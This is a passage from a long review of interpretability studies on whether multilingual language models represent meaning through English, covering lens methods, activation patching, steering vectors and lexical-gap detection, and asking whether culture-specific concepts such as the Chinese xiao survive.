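Testing single words in a rigid prompt is artificial, so Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the logit lens while models wrote freely. They chose 72 target words and wrote ten open-ended prompts for each, in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Each of four models generated 720 sentences. They counted each generated word as routed through English if its English equivalent appeared in the text that the lens decoded from the model's layers.

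When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat on calm water, the lens showed English words for *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* but not for *du* or *le*. More generally, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did. In a Dutch example, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the verb *kweken*, so the lens was probably picking up something about the planned content of the sentence beyond the next token.

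The share of Mandarin words that Schut and colleagues counted as routed through English varied a good deal between models. The table gives this share for each model, along with the number of training languages they list.

| Model | Languages in training | Mandarin words routed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 0.71 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 0.55 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 0.41 |

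Mandarin gives the clearest results of the four languages because its written words don't overlap with English ones. Dutch and English share some spellings, such as "water", so a decoded word could be either language. But only Aya was officially trained on Mandarin, so the three higher figures come from models writing in a language they don't officially support. Schut and colleagues suggest that models with more multilingual training rely less on English. They also suggest that smaller models may rely on it more, though Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and the lowest figure.

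They conclude that models make their main decisions in a space closest to English, and they reject the idea of a language-neutral space. Their evidence includes steering experiments, in which vectors made from English text worked best. The routing figures alone support a weaker conclusion, because a word counts as routed whenever its English equivalent appears in the decoded text, and the invented state $(0, 2, 6)$ would pass that test without containing any English.

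If the middle layers favour English because of the training text, a different mix of languages in that text should change which language they favour. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, applied the logit lens to three models of similar size as the models translated single words. In translation from English to Chinese, Llama 3.1-8B showed English through most of its layers and Chinese only near the end. Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 with extensive extra training in Chinese, showed Chinese through most of its layers. Aya-23-8B showed several languages at once in layers 20 to 27. English was still the strongest, but the others included Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target language.

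That example is flawed because English and Chinese were the two languages of the task, so both would probably have left some trace in any model. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) avoided this problem by using translation tasks in which English was neither the source nor the target language. Llama-2-7B still often gave English words a fairly high probability. The effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weakest in Apertus-8B, a Swiss model whose training data is about 40% non-English. The amount of English the lens finds therefore seems to depend partly on the model, not just on the lens.

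### Other readings of the same states

The logit lens assumes that middle layers encode information in the same way as the final layer, so that $U$ can score both. This is doubtful, because later layers may rotate or stretch the states before $U$ scores them. A variant called the tuned lens tries to correct for this with a mapping for each layer, made up of a matrix $A_j$ and a vector $b_j$. The mapping is trained so that scoring $A_j h_j + b_j$ with $U$ gives a prediction as close as possible to the final layer's.

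This correction can also hide real evidence of English. In the invented example, a tuned lens would learn that a 6 in the context coordinate ends up as a −3 in the language coordinate. Applied to $(0, 2, 6)$, it would produce $(-3, 2, 0)$ and print 花. It could also print 花 for $(1, 2, 6)$, which did contain the English word. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use the tuned lens for this reason. It is trained to predict the output, so if the output is Chinese, the training would "optimize away" any detour through English.

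Bayazit and colleagues compared both lenses with a third method that does not decode words. They collected hidden states from text in each language and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each language's states at every layer. These distributions give the probability that a new state belongs to each language. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from the middle layers and ran a language identifier on them. They tested up to 12 models and 27 languages.

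The three methods gave different results for the same hidden states. On multilingual exam-style questions, the logit lens put far more weight on English, while the tuned lens and the clouds put more on the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the clouds was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In the third quarter of these models' layers, the logit lens still showed a good deal of English, but the clouds already gave more weight to the language of the question. The results were closer for Apertus, where all three methods showed little English, although the clouds sometimes gave the most weight to a language that was neither English nor that of the prompt.

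The two results against English don't outweigh the one for it, because both methods have weaknesses. The tuned lens may well hide an English stage, as Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge. A cloud fitted to Chinese states can pick up anything that Chinese prompts share, including the script and how the tokenizer splits it. The cloud results were stable across subjects such as science and the humanities, but that check doesn't rule out an effect of script. Each method measures something real about a state, but which language counts as "the latent language" depends on the method.

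*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, corrects for the change between layers without training anything on the model's answers. The researchers calculated how small changes to the states at each layer affect the final states, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. The averages form a matrix $J_j$ for each layer, and $U$ scores $J_j h_j$ instead of $h_j$. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. They also report that the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the answer when a model had to work something out silently, which supports Wendler and colleagues' reason for avoiding it.

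Most of the paper concerns English prompts, but it also reports results for other languages. In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 (small). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, 大. When the researchers replaced the components for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长, the Chinese for "long", so the English-like part of the state affected the answer. The lens also showed the word "Chinese", as expected if the model has to keep track of which language to answer in.

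This is stronger evidence than a decoded word alone, because changing the English component changed the Chinese answer. But it is a single example, with a pair of words that translate easily. Another example from the same paper shows why a word decoded in one language is weak evidence that the model is thinking in that language. While Claude Opus 4.5 was reading fabricated search results in an English conversation, the lens returned "fake", "fraud" and the Chinese character for "fake".

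In another experiment, the model read a passage that was clearly in Spanish but never named the language, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" component in its hidden states for the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The Jacobian lens therefore misses some of the information about language that guides the model's writing. The components it picks out never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

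### Language identity at every layer

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found that the user's language was easy to identify from a model's middle layers. They ran 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. For each sentence, they averaged the hidden states of all its tokens. They then computed the centre of each language's sentences and checked which centre each sentence was nearest to. At layers 1, 8 and 16, between 98% and 99% of sentences were nearest to the centre for their own language. If the middle layers had kept only the meaning, the three versions of a sentence would have been about equally far from each centre.

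The result is compatible with the English pivot, although it seems to contradict it. A model that converted everything to English would still need to represent which language to answer in, and that information could be enough to sort the sentences by language. The first experiment also included no English sentences, so it cannot show whether the Spanish ones were closer to Spanish or to English. Martins and Dunn averaged over whole sentences, so their measure includes much information about the input words, whereas the logit lens studies look at the last token, where the model is predicting the next word.

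The experiment does show that the middle layers retain information about the source language, which is a modest reason for optimism about xiao. If the states for a Chinese question still differ systematically from those for its English translation, later layers can use the difference, though it may reflect only grammar and spelling. The pull towards a dominant neighbouring language also need not involve English. Martins and Dunn tested sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana*. From the fourth layer on, the model tended to place them closer to Spanish.

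### When the lens finds nothing

Failing to find a concept with the logit lens is no more conclusive than finding an English word. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) uses function vectors, which represent tasks such as giving the plural of a word. Nadaf made each vector by averaging the hidden states from prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average from prompts without any. Adding the vector to the hidden state for a new prompt often makes the model do the task. Across 12 tasks and six models, Nadaf compared how often the vectors worked with how often the logit lens could find the right answer in the unsteered model.

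In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the lens could not decode the answer at any layer. The reverse happened in only three. A simplified tuned lens closed one of the 14 gaps on which Nadaf tried it. A small neural network trained to read the unsteered states recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, so in those five the information was already present in a form that neither lens could read. In some of the other five, the answer may not have been present until the vector prompted the model to compute it. In Llama and Gemma, however, the lens readings hardly changed even after steering had succeeded.

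The tuned-lens result is somewhat weaker because Nadaf used a simplified version, which could rescale and shift each coordinate but not combine them. In the invented example, it could not have used the context coordinate to choose the language. The threshold for success was also low, at 10% accuracy, and the work is a preprint by a single independent researcher. Eleven of the tasks were entirely in English and the twelfth was translation from English to Spanish, so the experiments test the lens in general and provide little evidence about latent language. Still, they make it risky to conclude that a model lacks part of a concept just because no lens can find it.

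### Words with no English counterpart

Even with better lenses, this method could not test words that have no English counterpart. Wendler and colleagues defined the probability of English as the probability of the English word for the same thing, so they used 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that each had a single-token English translation. That definition works well for 花, which means "flower". For a word with no English counterpart, there is no token whose probability they could have recorded, so the test would give no result.

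One word in their example prompt does raise the problem. The prompt pairs *vertu*, French for "virtue", with 德 (*de*), as if the two were as interchangeable as *neige* and 雪, which both mean "snow". In the *Analects*, a ruler who governs by *de* is like the Pole Star, which stays in place while the other stars turn around it. *De* in this passage is both a good quality of character and a power to attract people without forcing them. A reader who knew only the word "virtue" would have no particular reason to expect that power.

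When the word to translate is *vertu*, the correct answer is 德, and "virtue" counts as its English version. A model that had lost everything distinctive about *de* would still get a perfect score, while one that kept the two concepts apart might be less likely to answer 德 and so score lower. This is not a flaw in the experiment, which was designed to study the path from one language to another and needed pairs that nobody would dispute. But a high score on such a test can't rule out the loss of culture-specific meaning.

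The gap-filling task has the same limitation in another form. Wendler and colleagues had GPT-4 write each description in English, then translated it into the other languages with DeepL. This works for a ball or a rock, but a description of xiao would start from an English account of filial piety, and the Chinese prompt would omit whatever that account left out. Schut and colleagues used free text and a wider range of words, but they also had to know each word's English equivalent before they could look for it. Their models routed content words through English most often, and moral terms are content words, but the measure does not show how to extend the finding to xiao or ubuntu.

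A researcher could apply a lens to a state for 孝, but the result would be hard to interpret. If the lens returned "obedience", the rest of the concept could still be present in the part of the state that the lens cannot detect. If it returned several words, such as "respect", "parents" and "duty", these could be imperfect labels for a rich concept or just words related to a thin one. When Claude read the single word "shark" in the Anthropic experiments, the Jacobian lens also returned "whale", "submarine" and "ocean", none of which is part of what "shark" means. The Anthropic researchers name the restriction to single tokens as a limitation of their lens, and add that abstract concepts whose content is spread over many tokens may be hard to read.

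We can distinguish these possibilities by testing what the model can do from the decoded state. Suppose the lens returns "obedience", but the model's output still classifies a son who pays for his parents' care and treats them with contempt as having failed in xiao. Then the decoded word was a poor label for a concept the model still had.

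## What happens when researchers change the hidden states or the training languages

A lens can print "obedience" for the state of 孝 without showing whether the later layers use that part of the state. They might instead produce the answer from information the lens doesn't show. A researcher can test this by changing the state, leaving the rest of the run alone, and checking whether the answer changes, since any difference would then be caused by the edit.

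Besides editing hidden states, researchers have trained models on different mixtures of languages. Both approaches are limited because an edited hidden state may be unlike any the model produces by itself, and a new training mixture changes much more than the middle layers.

### Moving a concept between runs

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used it to test whether Llama-2 stores a word's meaning separately from its language.

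They gave the smallest Llama-2 two translation prompts, each with five worked examples. The source prompt ended with the German word for "book", to be put into Italian. The target prompt ended with the French word for "lemon", to be put into Chinese. After layer $j$, they overwrote the last token's state in the target run with the one from the source run:

$$h_j^{\text{target}}(\text{last}) \leftarrow h_j^{\text{source}}(\text{last})$$

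The model then ran its remaining layers as usual. The answer depended on the layer at which they made the copy. These are the averages over 200 pairs of prompts, illustrated with the book and the lemon:

| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon (target) | Chinese (target) |
| 12–16 | *limone* | lemon (target) | Italian (source) |
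| 17–31 | *libro* | book (source) | Italian (source) |

Dumas and colleagues copied the last token's state from a prompt asking for the Italian word for "book" into one asking for the Chinese word for "lemon". Copying at layer 8 changed nothing, so the state held nothing specific to the translation by then. Copying at layer 14 produced the Italian word for "lemon", so the state carried the output language but not yet the concept. Neither prompt asked for that word, so the model can evidently combine one prompt's concept with the other's language. In a second experiment, they copied the states at the word to be translated, and the model produced the Chinese word for "book".

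Two explanations fit these results. The model might store meaning and language separately, so that the state for a word is roughly a concept part $z_C$ plus a language part $z_\ell$. Or it might store "the German book" as a single unit and learn a separate translation for each pair of languages. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for the same concept over five input languages: German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If the two parts are separate, the concept survives:

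$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging hidden states from prompts in different languages made the correct Chinese word more probable than using the state from a single prompt. If the model could not separate a concept from its language, averaging should have made the translation worse. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the improvement came from mixing languages. Five other models, including Aya, which was designed to be multilingual, showed the same pattern. Dumas and colleagues concluded that these models use language-agnostic concepts.

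A small flaw in the test is that Chinese was both the output language and one of the five input languages, so the average included the state for the word the model had to produce. Another experiment by Dumas and colleagues is less exposed to this problem. They inserted averaged states into a prompt that asked for a definition, and the model wrote definitions about as close to the dictionary's as when it was given the word itself. This also worked in French, which was not among the averaged languages.

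They compare the average to a majority vote. Averaging suits "book", because German and Russian speakers mean much the same thing by the word, but it is less reassuring for xiao (孝). Suppose one coordinate of the state records that a child's duties continue after the parents die. It might be 5 for 孝 and 0 for the usual translations in four other languages. The average would then be 1, so most of what distinguishes the concept would be removed as if it were noise. The model could still translate the average back into 孝, since no other Chinese word fits better, and that would count as a success in the experiment.

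Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only very simple concepts. They suggest testing language-specific ones such as *Waldeinsamkeit*, a German word for the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature when alone in the woods.

### Why English vectors steer other languages

Steering adds a vector to the hidden states to push the output in a chosen direction. To make a model write about love, a researcher can subtract the state for "hate" from the state for "love" and add a multiple of the difference:

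$$v = h_j(\text{love}) - h_j(\text{hate}), \qquad h_j \leftarrow h_j + \gamma v$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. If each state were exactly a concept part plus a language part, it would not matter which language the two words came from, because the language part would cancel:

$$(z_{\text{love}} + z_\ell) - (z_{\text{hate}} + z_\ell) = z_{\text{love}} - z_{\text{hate}}$$

French and English vectors would then be identical and work equally well.

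Schut and colleagues steered four models toward 72 target words by adding vectors to their hidden states. For each word, they made topic vectors from sentences in five languages, and they used a second vector to set the output language. They counted an attempt as successful if the model's sentence contained the target word and the model did not get stuck repeating itself. In general, English topic vectors worked best in all four models, even when the output was in another language. For example, a vector made from English sentences about animals was better at producing a French sentence about animals than one made from French sentences. Vectors for the same topic pointed in similar directions across languages, but each still carried some information about its source language. Schut and colleagues took these results as support for their view that models select such words in English.

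A shared space could produce the same result if models represent English more accurately than other languages. Suppose each language's vector is the same concept vector plus some error, $v_\ell = z + e_\ell$, and the error is smallest for English because the model has seen the most English. English vectors would then steer best. Averaging vectors over several languages would also work better than using a single language, because independent errors partly cancel. Dumas and colleagues found this advantage, and they similarly describe averaging as removing noise from the concept.

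So the two results are less opposed than the teams' conclusions, and a shared space with an English bias explains both. It is unclear whether English is nearer to the shared concepts or less noisy. Researchers could test this with a steering vector averaged from several languages other than English. That vector should work about as well as the English one if noise is the explanation, but the English vector should keep its advantage if the model selects words in English.

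Another experiment by Schut and colleagues shows both that the model shares facts across languages and that it favors English. They took a question about a country's capital in two languages and gradually blended the hidden states of one into those of the other. The model's accuracy on the blends stayed between its accuracies in the two languages, as it should if both use the same stored fact. But the blends were more likely to produce an answer in English.

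### A shared space with English as the default

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, made separate predictions about whether languages share a representation space and whether that space favors one language. They predicted that a sentence's hidden state is more similar to its translation's than to an unrelated sentence's. They also predicted that the shared space is "anchored" in the language that dominated training, so that hidden states lie closest to words in that language.

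Wu and colleagues tested the first prediction on 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. In all four models, hidden states were more similar for translations than for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. To test the second prediction, they decoded the middle layers of one of these models, BLOOM, which was trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages. They found no dominant language, and mostly symbols with no clear meaning. BLOOM therefore seems to share meanings across languages without basing them on any one language. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, English text passed through states closer to Chinese, the reverse of the usual pattern.

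Wu and colleagues then subtracted the vector for "Bad" from the vector for "Good" and added the result to Llama-3's hidden states while it continued Spanish tweets and Chinese product reviews. This shifted the sentiment of the text about as well as vectors made from the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words, with little damage to fluency. English had less of an advantage here than in Schut and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because it is easier to make a review more positive than to make it mention a particular word.

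The researchers also used a vector made from English number words to change how a model did arithmetic. When the model was about to complete "4=1+3", they pushed it towards writing 2 instead of 3. At the most effective strengths, the model wrote the smaller number and then added "+1" to make the sum correct in over 90% of cases, so the English vector changed what the model did next as well as the number it printed.

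Experiments of this kind do not identify which components inside the model are shared between languages. Anthropic asked whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run in parallel, or whether the model has "some cross-lingual core". In 2025, it traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, which are components that each respond to a narrow range of inputs, and mapped how the features affected one another and the answer.

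The three maps were similar. They shared features for the idea of an opposite, for smallness and for largeness, while other features depended on the language of the prompt. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three maps. The researchers then replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was writing. When they replaced "small" with "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot". The synonym features worked only at several times their normal strength, so the experiment shows that the French and Chinese circuits can use features taken from an English prompt, but not how much those circuits normally rely on them.

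The shared features for "large" still had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its translations, which depended more on additional language-specific features. The researchers concluded that the features are multilingual and that English is the default output. If xiao worked the same way, the model could use the same concept for Chinese and English questions but express it more easily in English.

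### When a model settles on a language

An English default could also appear at a particular stage of processing. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for sentences that a model translates well between one pair of languages but badly between another, such as well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the last token's hidden state from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. To separate content from language, they repeated this with a state from a good translation of an unrelated sentence.

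Qian and Scherrer copied hidden states in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, from runs that were translating either the same sentence or an unrelated one into English. They measured how much each copy improved the output's textual overlap with the correct English translation. Copying had little effect before layer 15. The state from the same sentence raised the score by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16, and the state from the unrelated sentence raised it by almost the same amounts, 7.8 and 28.5. Up to layer 16, then, the copied state supplied the instruction to write English but no information about the sentence. At layer 17, the state from the same sentence raised the score by 36.1 points, compared with 31.8 for the unrelated one.

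The change was clearer on multiple-choice reading questions that the model had answered wrongly in one language and correctly in another. Accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17 with the matching state, but stayed near the 25% expected from guessing with a state from another question.

When the donor run's output was in a language other than English, the switch usually came later, at about layers 22 to 24. The exceptions were other languages with plenty of training text and a Latin script, which switched the output at about the same layers as English. Switches from non-English runs also worked less often. For example, a state from an English-to-Swedish run changed the output from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish in at most 12% of cases. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and describe it as three stages: an English default, then the content, then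 the final choice of language.

The patching results don't fully support the word "default". The states that switched the output to English all came from runs in which the model was supposed to write English. The results show when that instruction takes effect, but not that a model writing Chinese passes through a stage in which it would otherwise answer in English. Qian and Scherrer's logit lens results provide some separate support for such a stage, subject to the weaknesses of that method. They also note that they patched only the last token, so information about the final language could already be present elsewhere.

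Their order partly agrees with the experiment by Dumas and colleagues, in which the output language also came before the concept. The donor language there was Italian, which uses the Latin script and has plenty of text online, so an early switch fits both studies. But the order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall in which the concept came before the language. Even if an English signal always came first, the content arriving one layer later might not be English in form.

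### Models trained on other mixtures

Baichuan-2's lean towards Chinese fits the idea that a model favours the main language of its training text. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of the same size trained on different amounts of Japanese. It applied the logit lens to 166 words, using the same kinds of task as Wendler and colleagues.

| Model | English and Japanese in training | Middle layers when the answer is Japanese |
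|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% and 0.1% | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2, then extra text with 10% and 90% | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% and 50% | Mostly Japanese |

The balance between Japanese and English in LLM-jp's middle layers also changed with the output language. Japanese words were more probable there than English ones when the model wrote Chinese, but less probable when it wrote French. The model seems to favour whichever of its two main languages is closer to the output language, so even a single model doesn't have a fixed latent language.

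Zhong and colleagues also asked the models, in Japanese, which month the new school term starts in Japan. The answer is April. In Llama-2's middle layers, the leading answer was "nine", for September, when American schools usually start. The correct answer appeared only in the later layers, but the model gave it as its final answer. "Nine" was the leading answer in only one late layer of Swallow and in no layer of LLM-jp.

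Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the worry about xiao, because the English-like state seems to contain an American fact as well as an English word. But it is a mild case, since the model corrected the error before answering. It is also a single question, read through the logit lens, and Zhong and colleagues did not change the state to see what the September reading contributed. A question about the school year has a single right answer that the later layers can look up. If the middle layers represented xiao as "obedience", no equally simple fact could correct it.

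Zhong and colleagues also measured how Swallow's hidden states change between layer 26, where English words are often strongest, and the last layer. They averaged the change over 30 pairs of words. Adding this average to the states at layer 26 was enough to turn the leading English words into Japanese ones, so for ordinary words the final conversion may do little more than change the language. Because this shift is the same for every word, it can't restore something particular to xiao. Anything distinctive would have to be in the state already or be added in some other way.

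All three of these models were trained on a good deal of English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models to control the mix of languages. They trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one more model on equal parts of the other four languages, with no English. A cross-layer transcoder is an auxiliary network that splits what each layer computes into features and connects them to features in later layers.

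For every feature $f$, they counted how often it was active in each language and turned the counts into shares $p_\ell(f)$. The entropy of these shares measures how multilingual the feature is:

$$H(f) = -\sum_{\ell} p_\ell(f) \log p_\ell(f)$$

A feature active only in Arabic scores zero, and one equally active in all five languages scores highest. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell near the end. This pattern held for every training mixture, including the one without English, where the score peaked at layers 5 and 6. Models therefore don't need English to develop a shared space.

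English still affected that space. As its share of the training text grew, the overlap between the other languages' features and English features rose from 77% to 84%. Together with the results for BLOOM and Baichuan-2, this suggests that training on several languages at once produces the sharing, while the mix of languages determines which one the shared space is closest to.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a feature means the same thing in every language. If a feature is active on words for duty to parents in all five languages, it counts as fully multilingual, even if it represents only what the five words have in common. A more encouraging example comes from the model with 20% English, where Harrasse and colleagues found Arabic features that connected *qalb*, "heart", with an older sense of change or transformation. English "heart" has no such sense, so the model had kept an association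 specific to Arabic alongside the shared features. These are small models, with at most 178 million parameters. Harrasse and colleagues saw a similar curve in a Llama model with about a billion, but caution that much larger models may work differently.

### Reasoning in Japanese

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English even when the question is in another language. If reasoning in English makes a model lose concepts like amae, training it to reason in Japanese might help it keep them. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained Swallow-8B, a version of Qwen 3 with extra Japanese training, by rewarding it for reasoning in Japanese and answering correctly. The resulting model, CAT-Thinking, did all of its reasoning on the tests in Japanese, even when the questions were in English.

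Rewards alone did not get the original Qwen 3 8B to switch to Japanese. Jinnai tried the same method on this model, which had not been trained on the extra Japanese text. After 15,000 training steps, Japanese characters appeared in only 6 of the 192 samples he checked, and only where the question had asked for Japanese. The model based on Swallow switched within a few hundred steps.

Jinnai then tested the models on moral and cultural questions. One test asks for judgments about everyday situations in Japan, another consists of moral scenarios from English speakers translated into Japanese, and a third checks for cultural bias. The scores are percentages:

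| Test | Qwen 3 | Swallow | CAT-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese everyday morality | 70.8 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Translated English morality | 72.9 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Cultural bias | 92.9 | 97.9 | 85.8 |

Swallow did much better than Qwen 3 on Japanese morality but only slightly better on the translated scenarios, which suggests that the extra Japanese text helped. Making the model reason in Japanese then lowered all three scores. Jinnai suspects that CAT-Thinking forgot some of its social judgment while training mostly on mathematics, code and logic, so the drop isn't evidence that Japanese is a poor language for moral reasoning. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that changing the language of the written reasoning is enough to restore cultural content.

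Jinnai also used the logit lens to measure how strongly each layer favoured non-English tokens over English ones. Swallow and CAT-Thinking were similar until the last few layers, where Swallow shifted towards English tokens and CAT-Thinking did not. The measure can't separate Japanese from Chinese, because the two share many characters. But when Jinnai read the decoded tokens, CAT-Thinking's seemed to be mostly Japanese from the early layers, while many of Swallow's were Chinese. He concludes that the switch to Japanese reasoning is more than a surface effect, though he treats the lens results as suggestive evidence rather than proof of a cause.

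Models also do some of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three models school mathematics problems in 11 languages and cut off the written reasoning at various points. Even with no written steps, the largest model solved about a fifth of the problems in languages such as English, French and Chinese, but it did much worse in Swahili and Telugu. On competition problems, the models rarely reached the answer with few or no written steps in any language.

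Liu and colleagues found that the correct answer emerged across the models' layers in a similar way in different languages. The pattern was close to the English one, especially in languages with plenty of training text and on problems that the model solved. They call this an English-centred pathway. But the languages would also resemble English if they all followed a common path that was not specific to English, so the similarity alone cannot show that the path is English. This is weaker evidence than patching or steering would provide, because Liu and colleagues changed the written text and only observed the hidden states.

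### What this means for the daughter's question

The first claim in the worry about xiao was that a model's middle layers represent Chinese text in a form closer to English than to Chinese. This is false of multilingual models in general, since the tilt toward English changes with the training text and BLOOM shows none. It is partly right for models trained mostly on English. They seem to use concepts that several languages share, and English is closer to those concepts, less noisy, or easier to produce from them. None of this requires the model to translate the daughter's question into English first.

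The second claim was that closeness to English shapes what the model writes. The steering experiments show that it can, because vectors made from English words changed Spanish, Chinese and French output in the intended direction. But they don show that the model's usual lean toward English affects its answers. To test that, researchers would need to remove the lean from a model answering in Chinese and see whether its advice changed. Training on a different mix of languages comes close, but it also changes what the model knows about China. In the school-term question, the lean was visible and the model still answered correctly.

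The test items limit both conclusions. The researchers mostly used opposites, capital cities, encyclopedia sentences, school mathematics and words for things that can be drawn. Sharing one concept across languages loses almost nothing in these cases. Jinnai tested moral judgment, but he examined the hidden states only on science, mathematics and coding problems.

Dumas and colleagues' definition experiment could be extended to xiao (孝). A researcher would insert the hidden state for 孝 from Chinese prompts and ask the model for a definition, then repeat this with the average of the hidden states for the word's translations. If only the first definition mentioned reverence, the duty to object or obligations to the dead, the model would have the full concept in Chinese, but the translations would not share it.

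## How models represent words that have no close English equivalent

Some Korean words have a one-word English translation and others don't. If a multilingual model replaced every Korean word with its nearest English equivalent, both kinds of word would lie equally close to some English word in the model's representation space. Researchers can check this by comparing those distances, without decoding any hidden state into tokens.

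### Detecting lexical gaps

Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, studied Korean and English emotion adjectives using a hand-annotated list that marks which words lack a single-word equivalent in the other language. They took from it 19 Korean gap words, 27 English gap words, such as "lovesick", and more than 200 words with translations in each direction. They placed each adjective in the sentence "I am ___", or its Korean counterpart, and extracted the adjective's vector from five models trained only on Korean and English.

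For each Korean word, they measured how close the nearest English word was. Plain cosine similarity is unreliable for this because some words lie close to almost everything, so they used a corrected score:

$$\text{CSLS}(x, y) = 2\cos(x, y) - r(x) - r(y)$$

Here $x$ is the Korean word's vector, $y$ is the English word's, and $r$ is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A high score means the two words are closer to each other than either usually is to words of the other language.

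Jung and colleagues repeated the measurement in 4,000 spaces for each direction of translation, varying the model, the layer, the treatment of the vectors and the sample of words. Gap words tended to score lower than translatable words in 94% of the Korean-to-English spaces and 97% of the English-to-Korean ones. They then trained a classifier to combine the scores into a probability that a word is a gap, which they call its "gappiness". A randomly chosen Korean gap word had a higher gappiness than a randomly chosen translatable word about 81% of the time, compared with 76% for English.

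The classifier identified 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones at a cut-off of 0.5. It also flagged some words that have translations, so the researchers recommend it for making shortlists for bilingual experts to check. It missed the English word "lovesick", which had a gappiness of 0.17, perhaps because the model builds the word's vector from smaller pieces. It also missed the Korean word 기고만장하다, which can mean either being enraged or being in one's glory, and only one of these senses lacks an English equivalent. A graded score suits xiao better than a yes-or-no label, because "obedience" and "respect" each capture part of its meaning.

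These results are evidence that the models do not completely replace Korean gap words with English near-equivalents. If they had, the gap words would have scored about as high as the others, and the classifier would have had nothing to detect.

The researchers took vectors only from the first and last few layers, while the English pivot hypothesis concerns the middle ones. But a model computes its last layer entirely from the layers before it, so a difference visible there must also be present in the middle in some form. The best single space for detecting Korean gap words came from a last layer. The result may not extend to models trained mostly on English, since these five were built for Korean. Gap words may also be rarer than average, and rare words can have low similarity scores because a model has learned them poorly.

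### Emotion words and the pull of English

An earlier study of emotion words, *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023), reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that developers use to turn text into vectors rather than to write answers, with similar models trained on English, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese alone.

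Vectors from two separately trained models can't be compared directly because each model has its own coordinates, so Havaldar and colleagues compared the distances between emotions instead. For joy, they listed its distances to the 270 other emotions in each model and calculated the correlation between the two lists. They did the same for every other emotion and averaged the 271 correlations. If both models place joy near elation and far from sadness, the correlation for joy is high even though the coordinates differ.

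| | Single-language model and multilingual model | English and this language, in separate models | English and this language, in the multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.76 | – | – |
| Spanish | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 |

The multilingual model arranged English emotions much as the English-only model did, but it arranged other languages' emotions quite differently from models trained only on those languages. It also made those arrangements more similar to the English one. Havaldar and colleagues concluded that multilingual training had anchored the other languages' emotion words to English.

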